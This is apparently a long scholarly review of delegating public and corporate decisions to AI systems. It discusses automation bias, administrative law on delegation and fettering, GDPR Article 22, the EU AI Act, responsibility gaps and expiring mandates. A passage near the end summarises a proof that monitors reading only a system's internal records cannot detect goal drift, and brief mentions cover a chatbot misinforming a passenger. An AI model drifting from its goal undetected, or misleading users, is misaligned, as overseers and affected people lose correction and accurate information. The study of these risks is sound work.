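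The Anthropic trial supports Green's empirical claim in a new setting. The bail judges support it too, since they mostly made worse decisions when they overrode a risk score. The Allegheny workers are a counterexample, because they often caught wrong scores. Green's claim is therefore too sweeping if it means that oversight never works. It is more defensible if it means that agencies must show their oversight works, because they cannot assume that their staff resemble the Allegheny workers. The legitimising effect of oversight is harder to measure, though easy to recognise. For example, when ProPublica asked the Department of Veterans Affairs about the contracts that a language model had marked for cancellation, the department replied that its staff had reviewed them.

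Green proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they should have to show that it suits the decision and that the proposed form of oversight works in experiments. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case. For the day centre, the council would have to test whether officers notice tired carers while using the system. A written rule that an officer makes the final decision would not be enough.

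### Designs that protect independent judgement

One way to reduce overreliance on AI advice is to have people decide before they see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this, along with making people wait for the advice and showing it only on request. Their 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations with these designs than when they received the advice and an explanation together. They liked the most effective designs least. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most from the designs.

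Committing first can also make people stubborn. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Players who used the Coach in the chip game also tended to stick with their first choice. Only 30.5% changed their offer after its comments, and those who had already decided to accept or decline an offer kept to their decision 96% of the time, even when the Coach advised the opposite. Players had only 60 seconds a turn, and the model took about ten of those to reply, so some may have lacked the time to reconsider.

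Sixty per cent of the analysts who had stated a view switched when Claude Code argued against it. They had at least an hour, and the agent made a careful case for one side. Deciding first does not guarantee independence, but it leaves a record of what the person thought beforehand, so the office can see when the advice changed the decision and ask why.

Changing the advice might help more than changing the order. The analysts heard a strong case for one option and little about the other. Turner suggests instructing the agent to make each choice explicit and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. The farming cooperative case has four choices with two options each, so an agent could run all 16 combinations and show which clear the threshold, leaving the analyst to defend the assumptions that matter. Nobody seems to have tested whether this reduces deference, and an agent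 that favours one side could still present it more attractively.

Approval prompts are a weaker protection. Anthropic found that users sometimes stop paying attention when an agent asks permission at every step, and its Plan Mode shows them the whole plan to review before work begins. This saves attention for the choices that matter, but an analyst who approves a plan containing the agent's four preferred options defers to the agent on all four at once. Zhu and colleagues propose a veto window, in which the agent acts unless the user objects in time. They warn that a user who feels obliged to check every action gains little from delegating. A veto also does not help an officer who has not noticed a problem.

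None of these designs gives the officer information that the system lacks. To get such information, the officer has to speak to some carers before opening the recommendation and write down what they said.

An office can also measure how far its staff defer to AI advice by giving two officers the same closed case with opposite recommendations and comparing their decisions. Using closed cases ensures that nobody is harmed. If each officer independently followed the advice 86% of the time, as the analysts did, the two would disagree in about three cases out of four.

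## What the law says about delegating discretion

An official who almost always follows an AI system's advice may have discretion in name only. Judges had rules about this long before AI. The oldest come from English common law, which judges build up case by case. Australia and Canada share much of it. European data protection law separately limits automated decisions about individuals.

### Who may decide

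When a statute gives someone discretion, that person may not delegate it unless the statute allows it. In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), the English Court of Appeal held that a port manager's suspension of some London dockers had no effect, because the power to suspend belonged to a local board that had no authority to delegate it. Daly, in *Accountable Automated Decision-making*, suggests that this principle explains why legislatures in Canada and Britain passed laws permitting automation in certain cases. Britain's Social Security Act 1998, for instance, lets a computer make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for running it. Daly adds that decisions made under such a law must still follow the other rules of administrative law.

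Ministers have more room to delegate. During the Second World War the British government requisitioned a food company's factory, and the company objected that a civil servant had made the decision instead of a minister. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the Court of Appeal upheld the decision because no minister could personally attend to everything. The official's decision was legally the minister's own, and the minister answered to Parliament for it. Lord Greene, who gave the judgment, added that a minister would also have to answer to Parliament for leaving an important matter to someone too junior.

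The law is unsettled on whether the Carltona principle covers software. A minister can answer to Parliament for a department's computers as well as its staff. But Lord Greene was writing about responsible officials, and Parliament would have had less need for the 1998 Act if his principle already covered computers.

The principle would not help the day centre in any case, because it applies to government departments, not councils. In England and Wales, the Local Government Act 1972 lets a council act through a committee, a sub-committee, an officer or another council. Software is not on that list. The officer may still ask a system for a recommendation, but if the recommended hours took effect whenever nobody objected, a carer could argue that no one with authority had made the decision.

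### Closing one's ears to new circumstances

An authorised officer can still act unlawfully by applying a fixed rule to every case, which lawyers call *fettering* a discretion. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), the government could give firms grants towards new equipment, but its policy was to refuse them for items costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent about £4 million on gas cylinders costing around £20 each. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the government could have such a rule as long as it was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. The company lost because the government had listened to it.

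A decision issued by the right official can still be unlawful if someone else effectively made it. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), the housing minister refused permission to dig gravel on a farm because his policy was to refuse whenever the Minister of Agriculture objected. The court quashed the refusal. It held that the housing minister had fettered his discretion and that the Minister of Agriculture had in effect made the decision.

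An officer who approves the system's recommended hours every year is in much the same position. Suppose the daughter calls in April to say she has a new job. The system has no field for this, so its recommendation stays the same, and the officer approves it because the office always does. The council has then ignored new information as completely as it would under a written rule against exceptions. If the officer had considered the call but kept the hours the same because of the staff contracts, the decision would probably have been lawful.

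The rule against fettering mainly helps people who speak up, and most of the carers do not. A duty to inquire comes closer to protecting them. In the *Tameside* case (1976), Lord Diplock said that a decision-maker must take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer the right question. A carer could argue that the council should have asked why its monthly meetings were empty. But courts leave authorities a wide choice about how much to investigate, so she would probably have to show that no reasonable council would have relied on the January survey.

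Covilla (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, answers the charge that learning systems fetter discretion. He points out that they update their models, much as people learn from experience, and argues that a responsible official can authorise what the algorithm does. This is a good answer for a system regularly retrained on the right outcomes. A model retrained every January on headcounts still could not take the daughter's news into account. A language model could if the officer typed in what she said on the call, so the risk of fettering would then depend more on the officer's habits than on the technology.

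American law has no equivalent of the rule against fettering, as Pasquale (2025) notes in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, drawing on Yee-Fui Ng's comparative study of automated government. American lawyers instead ask whether a rigid system counts as a formal rule or as guidance. If an algorithm binds the officials who use it, the agency may have to treat it as a formal rule and invite public comment before adopting it, whereas an agency can change guidance without publishing anything. Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, considers it unclear what would make an algorithm one or the other.

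### A letter that nobody meant to send

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. The official handling the request typed some details into a template and had a computer send the resulting letter, which he did not read. In the letter, the office agreed to accept a "payout figure" of A$839,115.43, including interest, by 30 January 2015. Pintarich's bank relied on the letter to lend him money, and he paid on time. In 2016 the office decided to waive only a very small part of the interest.

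In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges in the Federal Court of Australia agreed that the natural reading of the letter was that the payment would settle the whole debt, but two still ruled against Pintarich. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The official had reached no conclusion about the interest, and he wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive so much.

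Justice Kerr dissented. He thought a court should ask whether the agency had followed its normal practices and whether the world at large would regard the result as a decision. Otherwise an agency could disown a letter by claiming that its official had meant something else. He accepted that decisions usually involve a human mental process, but thought this might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He also doubted the majority's expectation that such mix-ups would be rare, because officials and automated systems increasingly depend on each other.

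The case concerned a template rather than AI, and the majority stressed that its facts were unusual. But if a decision needs a human conclusion, a person who receives a favourable letter from a fully automated system may be unable to rely on it. A carer who took a job after being promised a five o'clock finish in an automatic message would have good reason to prefer Kerr's approach. Legislators can avoid the problem by making the computer's output count as the agency's decision, as Australia has done for registering business names.

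### Scores that settle the matter

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can at least insist that a human intervenes, give their point of view and contest the result. Even under an exception, an automated decision may use health data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

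Having a person sign off a score does not always take the decision outside Article 22. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) established this in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA reported negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but kept secret what went into it, and said that the lenders made the actual decisions.

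In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused almost everyone whose score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted, OQ could not have found out how her score was calculated, because the bank did not know and SCHUFA would not have had to tell her. Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The CJEU added that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

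The majority in Pintarich asked whether an official had reached a conclusion in their own mind, whereas the CJEU asked how far the score determined the outcome. The CJEU did not say how much reliance counts as drawing "strongly" on a score. A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score does draw strongly on it. An office like Allegheny County's might not, since its workers often declined to follow the tool.

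The reasoning also relied on the score and the refusal coming from different organisations. If one council both ran the system and made the decision, a court would be more likely to ask whether the officer's involvement was genuine. Guidance from European data protection authorities requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result.

Article 22 of the GDPR would apply if the council automatically scored each carer's need for respite care, but probably not if it set a single timetable based on a headcount. Article 5 may be more useful to people whose lives have changed. It requires personal data to be accurate and, "where necessary, kept up to date", and the organisation using the data must be able to demonstrate this. If the council scored a carer on last year's answers, the carer could rely on that duty.

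### The explanation a person is owed

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused to give a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit insufficient. Her credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary. An Austrian court found that the agency had not given her the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the GDPR guarantees. When she tried to enforce that ruling, another court asked the CJEU what the agency had to tell her.

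According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for CK to understand which of her data it used and how. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be a suitable way to do this. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. If the agency claims the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much she may see.

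Daly wrote in 2023 that people had no free-standing right to an explanation beyond high-level information about how a system worked. The ruling supersedes that view for decisions covered by Article 22, and could also help people correct outdated information about themselves. Suppose a carer learns that the council refused her respite care because of a survey she filled in eighteen months ago, and that her present working hours would have changed the result. She then knows what to correct. But if the form had no place for her working hours, the explanation could be complete and accurate without mentioning them.

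### Human oversight by design

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include assessing creditworthiness and deciding who is eligible for essential public services, but recommending a timetable is probably not one.

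These duties do not apply yet. Most were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 guarantees that a person can override a system, but it doesn't ensure that they will do it well. The bail judges already had that power, and most of them made worse decisions when they used it. Covilla also points out that the final Act does not require a human to decide appeals against AI decisions, although the European Parliament had proposed such a requirement. If a person decided the appeal, the carer could tell them about her new job.

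Canada's federal directive on automated decisions requires a person to make the final decision when the likely impact is rated high. Daly objects that the rating depends partly on whether the effects are reversible. He argues that the Robodebt calculation might have escaped the requirement because the agency could cancel a debt.

### Reforms in Britain and Australia

Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The near-ban on automated decisions with significant effects now covers only those that use sensitive data, such as health records. With other data, organisations may generally automate such decisions if they tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if it had no meaningful human involvement. When judging this, organisations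 must consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

Most of these safeguards, like the remedies Bovens and Zouridis proposed, depend on the person speaking up. But a day centre for people with dementia would often use health data, so the stricter rule would still apply to many automated decisions about its users.

In Australia, the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions. Agencies would have to explain in plain language that they use automation, give people a clear way to seek review, and let independent experts examine their algorithms. The government agreed, and in November 2024 the Attorney-General's Department began consulting on a framework. Under a narrower change that takes effect on 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act will have to disclose in their privacy policies what personal information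 they use in automated decisions that could significantly affect people.

Independent experts could have exposed the flaw in the Robodebt formula early. A line in a privacy policy probably would not have done so.

### Which discretions a machine may exercise

German law has one of the strictest rules. An authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a statute permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Covilla thinks this goes too far. He finds no comparable ban in Spanish, EU or American law, and argues that some discretion consists of spotting patterns, which machine learning does well.

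Covilla's main example is a health authority that inspects fruit sellers. It cannot visit them all, so someone has to choose which to visit, perhaps on a hunch or because a shop has had rotten fruit before. Covilla would let an algorithm make that choice by itself, but not impose a penalty, because a penalty affects the seller's rights. In public purchasing, he would let algorithms help officials write the criteria for comparing bids, but not decide what to buy or how much to spend, since those are policy choices. He also excludes decisions that require reasoning about causes in the particular case.

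On this view, a system could choose which carers the officer should phone first. The officer would still decide the opening hours, which requires weighing the daughter's rest against her father's routine and working out why the carers are late.

Covilla's distinction between choosing whom to inspect and deciding what happens to them is less safe than it looks. Daly observes that courts rarely review how an agency directs its enforcement, partly because evidence of unfair targeting is hard to get. Mistakes in selection, where Covilla trusts algorithms most, would therefore tend to stay hidden. The Dutch childcare model only selected applications for review, but the authorities suspended payments to the people it selected. Whether selection is harmless depends on what the office does next, such as making a friendly phone call or opening a fraud investigation.

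### Whose reasons they are

Public authorities often have to give reasons for a decision. Covilla argues that when a decision rests on correlations, a proper explanation of those correlations can serve as the reasons. He concedes that text generated from patterns may not reflect any underlying rationale, but replies that officials' stated reasons don't always reflect their real ones either.

Pasquale disagrees, and wants a person to think through the arguments and write the reasons except in simple, low-stakes cases. His example is Nevada's unemployment agency, which planned to have a language model analyse hearing transcripts and documents and recommend a ruling on each appeal, which a human referee would then sign or revise. The agency expected to cut the work from three hours to five minutes.

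Pasquale argues that a language model merely predicts words and has no experience of the hardship a ruling can cause. This claim is open to the same doubts as other arguments that machines must care in order to judge well, but his legal argument does not depend on it. In the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), a minister had to consider objections to a development on land that some First Nations women held sacred, and he relied on a summary. Justice Burchett held that the minister had to "apply his own mind to the issues". Staff could help him find out what the objections were, but he could not simply adopt their view of how much weight the objections deserved. Relying on even a perfect summary would have failed this test, whether a lawyer or a language model wrote it. However, the duty came from the wording of a particular statute and does not bind every official.

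Pasquale admits that it can be very hard to establish afterwards whether someone really considered a case. Time records can help. In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration* (2017), an Australian minister had cancelled two men's visas after spending at most 43 minutes on the two cases together, which had more than 700 pages of submissions. The Federal Court concluded that he had not given them proper consideration. A court could conclude the same about a referee who signs a contested ruling after five minutes.

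Covilla is right that people also give reasons that did not influence their decisions. The analysts in Anthropic's experiment did this when they justified their choices with the agent's arguments. Notes the officer wrote before opening the system's draft would give a court better evidence of independent thought than the polished final reasons.

### Company directors

Directors may delegate widely, but Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires them to exercise independent judgement and, when promoting the company's success, to have regard to the interests of employees, suppliers and the community. After a trader's hidden losses destroyed Barings Bank, the High Court held in *Re Barings (No 5)* (1999) that directors may trust competent staff to a reasonable extent, but must still understand the business and supervise what they have delegated.

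Directors cannot delegate some tasks at all. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), directors of the Australian property group Centro had approved accounts that misclassified about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt. They had relied on management and the auditors, but the Federal Court held that they had to read and understand the accounts themselves. A board may therefore have an AI system forecast how closing a factory would affect its workers, but directors who approved the closure based only on the system's summary would be taking a legal risk.

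## Ethical positions on delegation and accountability

A court can decide who is liable for a decision without deciding whether it is fair to blame them. Suppose the day centre's officer approves the ten-to-four hours for another year, as the system recommends. The daughter, who has been arriving late since March, collapses from exhaustion in June, and her father spends three weeks in a care home he doesn't know. The council opens an inquiry and finds the officer's name on the approval.

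### Authority, knowledge and a real chance to act

The inquiry can fairly hold the officer answerable only if the officer had the authority to choose other hours, knew or could reasonably have found out how the present hours were affecting the carers, and had a real chance to change the outcome. A real chance requires time and information as well as the option to reject.

The officer had the same authority after the daughter's interests shifted. But nobody detected the shift, so the officer didn't know about it and had little chance to act, since people rarely override a recommendation they have no reason to doubt. Ignorance isn't always an excuse, though. Aristotle observed that lawgivers punish people whose ignorance comes from carelessness, because they could have taken care. An officer who had a free morning every month and never visited the centre was careless in this way. If the council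 gave the same officer thirty centres and judged the officer by the speed of approvals, most of the blame belongs to whoever arranged the work. In either case the officer may owe the daughter an explanation, because a person can be answerable for a decision without being to blame for it.

### Machines that nobody could predict

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can leave nobody to hold responsible. People have traditionally held a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because that person could predict and control it. A machine that keeps learning in use may act in ways that neither could have foreseen. Matthias thought society had to choose between giving up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, and facing a *responsibility gap* that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close. The Stanford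 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* adds that people expect an account of what went wrong, and that complex systems make it harder to say who was responsible.

The day centre's headcount system doesn't create such a gap, because anyone could have foreseen that carers' lives would change within a year and that a headcount would not show it. Whoever chose the headcount, and whoever let the January survey stand, can answer for the result. A language model that reads the staff's notes is a harder case. It might pass on remarks about tired carers for months and then, after an update from its supplier, start leaving them out as small talk. Nobody at the council chose this or could easily have predicted it.

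But managers can't predict everything a new employee will do either, and they still answer for whom they hired and how they supervised them. Running an unpredictable system without checking its output is also a choice people make. Matthias may still be right that nobody deserves blame for a particular omission, but somebody has a duty to explain it and put it right. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on where autonomous systems need human judgement, cites a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger they could claim a discounted fare after the trip. The airline tried to shift responsibility onto the chatbot, but the tribunal rejected this.

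Even when an institution accepts responsibility for an AI system's decisions, the system itself may have no stake in them. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, observes that a human operator knows a bad choice could damage their career, whereas a model has no career to damage. The consequences therefore reach only the people and institutions around the model. He agrees that organisations should be liable, but argues that liability will mostly matter after the harm unless it produces controls before the system acts. One of his proposals is that the process that suggests an action should never be its only approver and auditor. At the day centre, the system that recommends the hours should not also write the yearly report on whether the carers are content.

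Fear of consequences makes people careful about risks they can see, so it does less to prevent harm from an undetected shift in stakeholders' interests. It can also lead them to worse decisions. The bail judges who faced re-election followed more recommendations to detain, with hardly any effect on misconduct.

### Blaming the nearest person

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes the opposite mistake, in which people blame someone who had little control. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who protects an automated system's reputation by taking the blame when it fails. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot switched off, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at that height lost control. All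 228 people on board died. The pilots' errors are easier to identify than the way years of automated flying had left them unprepared.

An undetected shift makes it easy to treat the officer in the same way. The file shows that the officer had full formal power to choose other hours, but it doesn't show that they never received a cue to do so. The inquiry could test whether the officer was at fault by giving other competent officers the same screen and workload. If most of them also approved the hours, the blame would belong mainly with the design of the job, but if most phoned to check, calling the officer a crumple zone would be an excuse.

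### Meaningful human control

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for *meaningful human control* over autonomous systems such as weapons and self-driving cars. The first, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the human reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The second, *tracing*, requires that its actions can be traced back to at least one person who helps design or use it, understands what it can do, and knows that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Neither condition requires a person to approve every decision.

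An AI system can stop tracking stakeholders' interests when their circumstances change, even if the system works as it did before. Suppose software recommends a centre's opening hours based on its headcount. When the hours didn't suit carers, they used to take their relatives to another centre across town. The headcount fell, so the recommendation roughly reflected the carers' reasons. Then the other centre closed. The carers now keep coming even when the hours are bad for them, so the software no longer responds to what matters to them.

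Tracing can still hold when tracking fails in this way. If the officer understands that the system only counts heads, they can answer for relying on it despite that limit. If nobody understands the system, the carers lose both protections. Tracing can also fail while tracking holds, as when an opaque model keeps giving good advice that no one at the council could defend to a councillor.

The two conditions do not determine whose reasons are relevant. A system might respond to the council's reasons for saving money but not to the daughter's need for rest. Somebody has to decide whose reasons count before anyone can test whether the system responds to them.

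Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, argues that agents built on language models make control even harder. A military commander might tell such an agent to find out which truck is carrying a hostage, and the agent would decide which sensors to consult and how to reconcile conflicting reports. Davidovic argues that the agents are useful because of these abilities, which she calls initiative and interpretation, but that the same abilities leave human judgement without real effect in the part of the process where the agent works. She concludes that armed forces cannot justifiably use some of these agents in lethal settings for the foreseeable future.

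The officer who asks an agent to find out whether the hours still suit the carers likewise lets it choose whom to message and decide what counts as a complaint. The agent could also discover that the daughter is exhausted, which the headcount would never show. The abilities that help a system follow a shift therefore also move part of the decision away from the officer. Davidovic's conclusion has much less force here, because the officer has weeks to decide and can phone a few of the carers the agent described as content.

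These conditions help show when somebody can fairly answer for a delegated decision, but people who accept all of them still disagree about which decisions to delegate.

### Decisions that should stay human

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve *individual justice*, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. This idea is attractive because two carers with identical files can have very different lives. A system that works from the files will treat them alike, whereas an officer can ask each of them what the file leaves out.

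Sabera makes a similar argument about criminal justice in *Beyond "Fairness"*. She holds that using predictions to punish people infringes their right to be treated as individuals, and that fairer or more accurate predictions would not solve this. A defendant could still complain that the court lengthened his sentence because of what other people like him had done, even if the forecast about him was right.

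Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that when a judge sentences someone or a doctor withholds treatment, respect for that person requires a human being to endorse the decision, knowing what it will mean for that person's life. Her argument applies however the decision-maker reasons, and even if an AI system would have reached the same conclusion. She doubts that the power to override an AI system is enough, because people are under pressure to go along with its output. She also thinks that people who hand over such decisions lose the habit of taking responsibility.

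Parts of this argument are overstated. Susienka writes that we can learn nothing about any individual case from probability, but a patient deciding on an operation has good reason to ask how many people survive it. Human beings also generalise when they judge. The officer who mistakes the daughter's lateness for carelessness is probably thinking of earlier carers who were careless.

A more serious objection is that some people receive more individual consideration than others. Binns himself warns that uneven use of human judgement could create new inequities, and that individual justice is difficult to reconcile with consistency and non-discrimination. A carer who speaks confidently at meetings may get an exception, while the carers who have stopped coming get the standard hours. Many human decisions also fall well short of what Susienka describes. The bail judges, for instance, usually decided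 before the hearing. Her argument therefore supports giving officials more time at least as much as it supports keeping machines out of these decisions.

The position is also difficult to turn into a legal right. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, points out that no jurisdiction has precisely defined such a right. He finds no general justification for it and instead favours a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which he thinks would better address worries about due process, privacy and discrimination. Such a right would help the daughter only if somebody recalibrated the machine after her life changed.

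### What 777 people found acceptable

Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, asked 777 people in the United States how they felt about these decisions. They recruited participants between April and August 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant saw one of four invented scenarios, chosen at random, in which either employees or an automated system assessed a risk, such as a borrower defaulting. Participants rated how acceptable each arrangement was on a five-point scale and explained their answers. The table shows how many rated each one at least "somewhat acceptable".

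| Scenario | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Job application | 75.8% | 44.3% |
| Mortgage | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% |
| Medical insurance | 49% | 48% |

The preference for human decisions was statistically significant in every scenario except insurance. Some participants said they preferred them because a human can see that someone has changed. The paper's title comes from a participant in the prison scenario describing what automated systems miss. Another, in the mortgage scenario, thought a human could recognise that an applicant whose past record looked risky was "now in a better position". Participants also worried about employees' prejudices, moods and quotas.

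These answers show what people want from a decision-maker, but they are not evidence that human decision-makers provide it. In studies of surrogates, for example, many couples overestimated how well they knew each other's wishes. The scenarios in the survey were hypothetical, and Bosri and colleagues did not know which participants had been through a decision like the one they rated, so the survey provides little evidence about people whom an automated system has actually turned down. Participants rated decisions made by either a person or a system, and an official who decides with a system's advice might have scored differently from both.

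Other answers fit less well with the idea that people mainly want individual consideration. When some participants had to choose between accuracy and avoiding bias in an automated system, 68% to 80% of them, depending on the scenario, chose accuracy, even though the system then favoured one group. But the favoured group was brunettes, and participants might have minded more if it had been a racial group.

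### Delegating to whichever does better

Coglianese and Lai argue that an agency should ask whether a system does a particular task better than its staff. They list problems with human decision-making, including fatigue and the pressure for consensus that silences doubters in a group. Officials who rule on American disability benefits, for example, differ markedly in the results they reach. Coglianese and Lai also cite research suggesting that machine learning could help regulators identify up to 600% more violators of water pollution rules by better selecting which sites to inspect. They add that a fault in one shared algorithm may be easier to correct than the habits of many officials.

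The best argument for this position is that it compares the options a council actually has. A council that keeps the officer in charge because the system makes mistakes, without checking how often the officer makes them, may leave more carers exhausted.

Coglianese and Lai suggest that automation could make government more accountable, because someone must state a learning algorithm's goal with mathematical precision. A councillor can challenge the target "maximise filled places" more easily than an officer's unspoken priorities. But a precise target can still go out of date, for example if the carers' interests change between January and spring. Trial results can go out of date too, so a council that tested the system on last year's carers would need to test it again.

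Solove and Matsumi (2024) object that machines decide in a fundamentally different way from people, that bias often persists, and that the differences are greatest where a decision requires a moral or value judgement. At the day centre, a trial could show whether the officer or the system better predicts which carers will need later hours. To compare their judgement of how to weigh the daughter's rest against her father's routine, the council would first have to agree on the right balance, and the trial would then measure how closely each matched the council's view.

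Defenders of measured performance can point out that nobody has measured how well the officer weighs the interests either, so the objection does not show that the officer does it well. But the officer can at least be required to defend the balance to the carers, who may persuade the council to change it.

### Fitting delegation to the task

Each of an officer's tasks needs its own decision about delegation, because forecasting attendance in August is different from deciding whose needs come first. In *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, Young, Bullock and Lecy define discretion as carrying out tasks that require nontrivial decisions. They compare human discretion with "artificial discretion" across tasks that vary in how specific they are and how complex their environment is. They suggest that AI can handle more cases, reduce costs and improve quality, but that it also raises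 serious concerns about equity, manageability and political feasibility. In a separate article, Justin Bullock sorts tasks by complexity and uncertainty.

DeBardeleben also considers how hard an action is to undo. He would trust a system that only summarises records more readily than one that can change them. A delegated decision about opening hours can have permanent effects, even though the council can change the hours back next month. A daughter who gives up her job because the centre closes at four may never get it back. The council therefore has to judge reversibility by a decision's effects on stakeholders, and keeping the existing hours can do permanent harm as easily as changing them.

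Sorting tasks is difficult because it is done in advance, and a shift in interests can later make a routine task hard without changing its description. In January, renewing the hours took little judgement. By spring it took a lot, but the task was still on the system's list as "renew opening hours".

Officials also pick up many of their cues during routine work. If a system takes over the calls about transport, the officer loses the conversation in which the daughter might have mentioned her father's hospital stays. The Dutch grant officials had much less reason to phone students once computers made the decisions. A council could use the time it saves for visits to the centre, but only if it protects that time from other work.

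### Mandates that expire

Legislatures sometimes attach a sunset clause to emergency powers, so that the powers end on a set date unless renewed. A council could delegate to a system on similar terms. The system would set the hours within agreed limits, and the decision would return to the officer after a fixed period, or earlier if circumstances changed. The main attraction is that the officer would get the decision back even if nobody had noticed a shift in interests.

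*The Ineliminable Anchor* gives a formal argument for this position, although Li, Liu and colleagues propose regular checks rather than expiry dates. They prove that if two runs of a system leave identical internal records, but the system has drifted from its goal in only one of them, no monitor that reads only the record can be right about both. Suppose the day centre has the same headcount in two springs, but its carers are rested in one and exhausted in the other. Any program that reads only the headcount must give the same verdict on both springs. Adding a second program that reads the same headcount cannot help, because telling the two springs apart requires information from outside that record.

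The paper also derives how far apart the checks can be. If each unit of work is correct with probability at least p, given that all earlier ones were correct, then L units in a row are all correct with probability at least p^L. To keep that guarantee at or above a target τ, the longest gap between checks is

L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.

We can use the same formula to set the length of a mandate. Suppose the chance p that a carer's needs stay the same for another month is 0.95.

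| Required chance that a carer's record is still right | Longest mandate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 13 months |
| 80% | 4 months |
| 90% | 2 months |

At this rate, a council that surveys carers once a year accepts that 46% of the answers will be out of date by the next survey. The rate is invented, but the council could estimate the real one by phoning a sample of carers every month. Calling all forty carers for fifteen minutes each before every four-monthly renewal would take 30 hours a year.

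A rule that ends the mandate when circumstances change is harder to write. If forty carers' needs change independently at the same rate, the chance that nobody's needs change in a month is 13%, so a mandate that ended with any change would rarely last long. The council could set a threshold, such as five carers arriving late three times in a month. That threshold would require a record of arrival times, and it would miss a carer who arrives on time but has stopped sleeping, so a fixed date is still needed as a backstop.

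The main danger is that renewal becomes another habitual approval. An officer who renews the mandate by asking the system whether anything has changed will hear about the headcount. Returning a decision to a person does not guarantee a better decision. Li, Liu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. They also cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that automation gives operators less practice while leaving them the hardest cases. An officer who sets the hours only when a mandate runs out may therefore have forgotten how to set them.

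Renewing the mandate is a formality unless the officer speaks to carers first and the decision returns to someone who can change what is wrong. Li, Liu and colleagues insist that the person or institution with authority over a system's goal must keep the power to revise it. If the officer can change the hours but not the target for filled places, the mandate should return to the council committee that set the target.

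The council must also decide what happens if nobody acts by the deadline. Closing the centre would hurt the carers, while letting the system continue would make the deadline meaningless. The existing hours could stay in place for a few weeks and count as the officer's own decision, which would give the officer a strong reason to review them.

### The day centre under each position

| Position | Who sets the hours | How the carers' exhaustion could come to light |
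|---|---|---|
| Some decisions must stay human | The officer, after talking to each family | The daughter mentions it in the conversation |
| Measured performance | The officer or the system, whichever did better in a trial | The trial scores carers' wellbeing as well as attendance |
| Fitting delegation to the task | The officer, while the system forecasts attendance and drafts rotas | The officer keeps the tasks that involve contact with carers |
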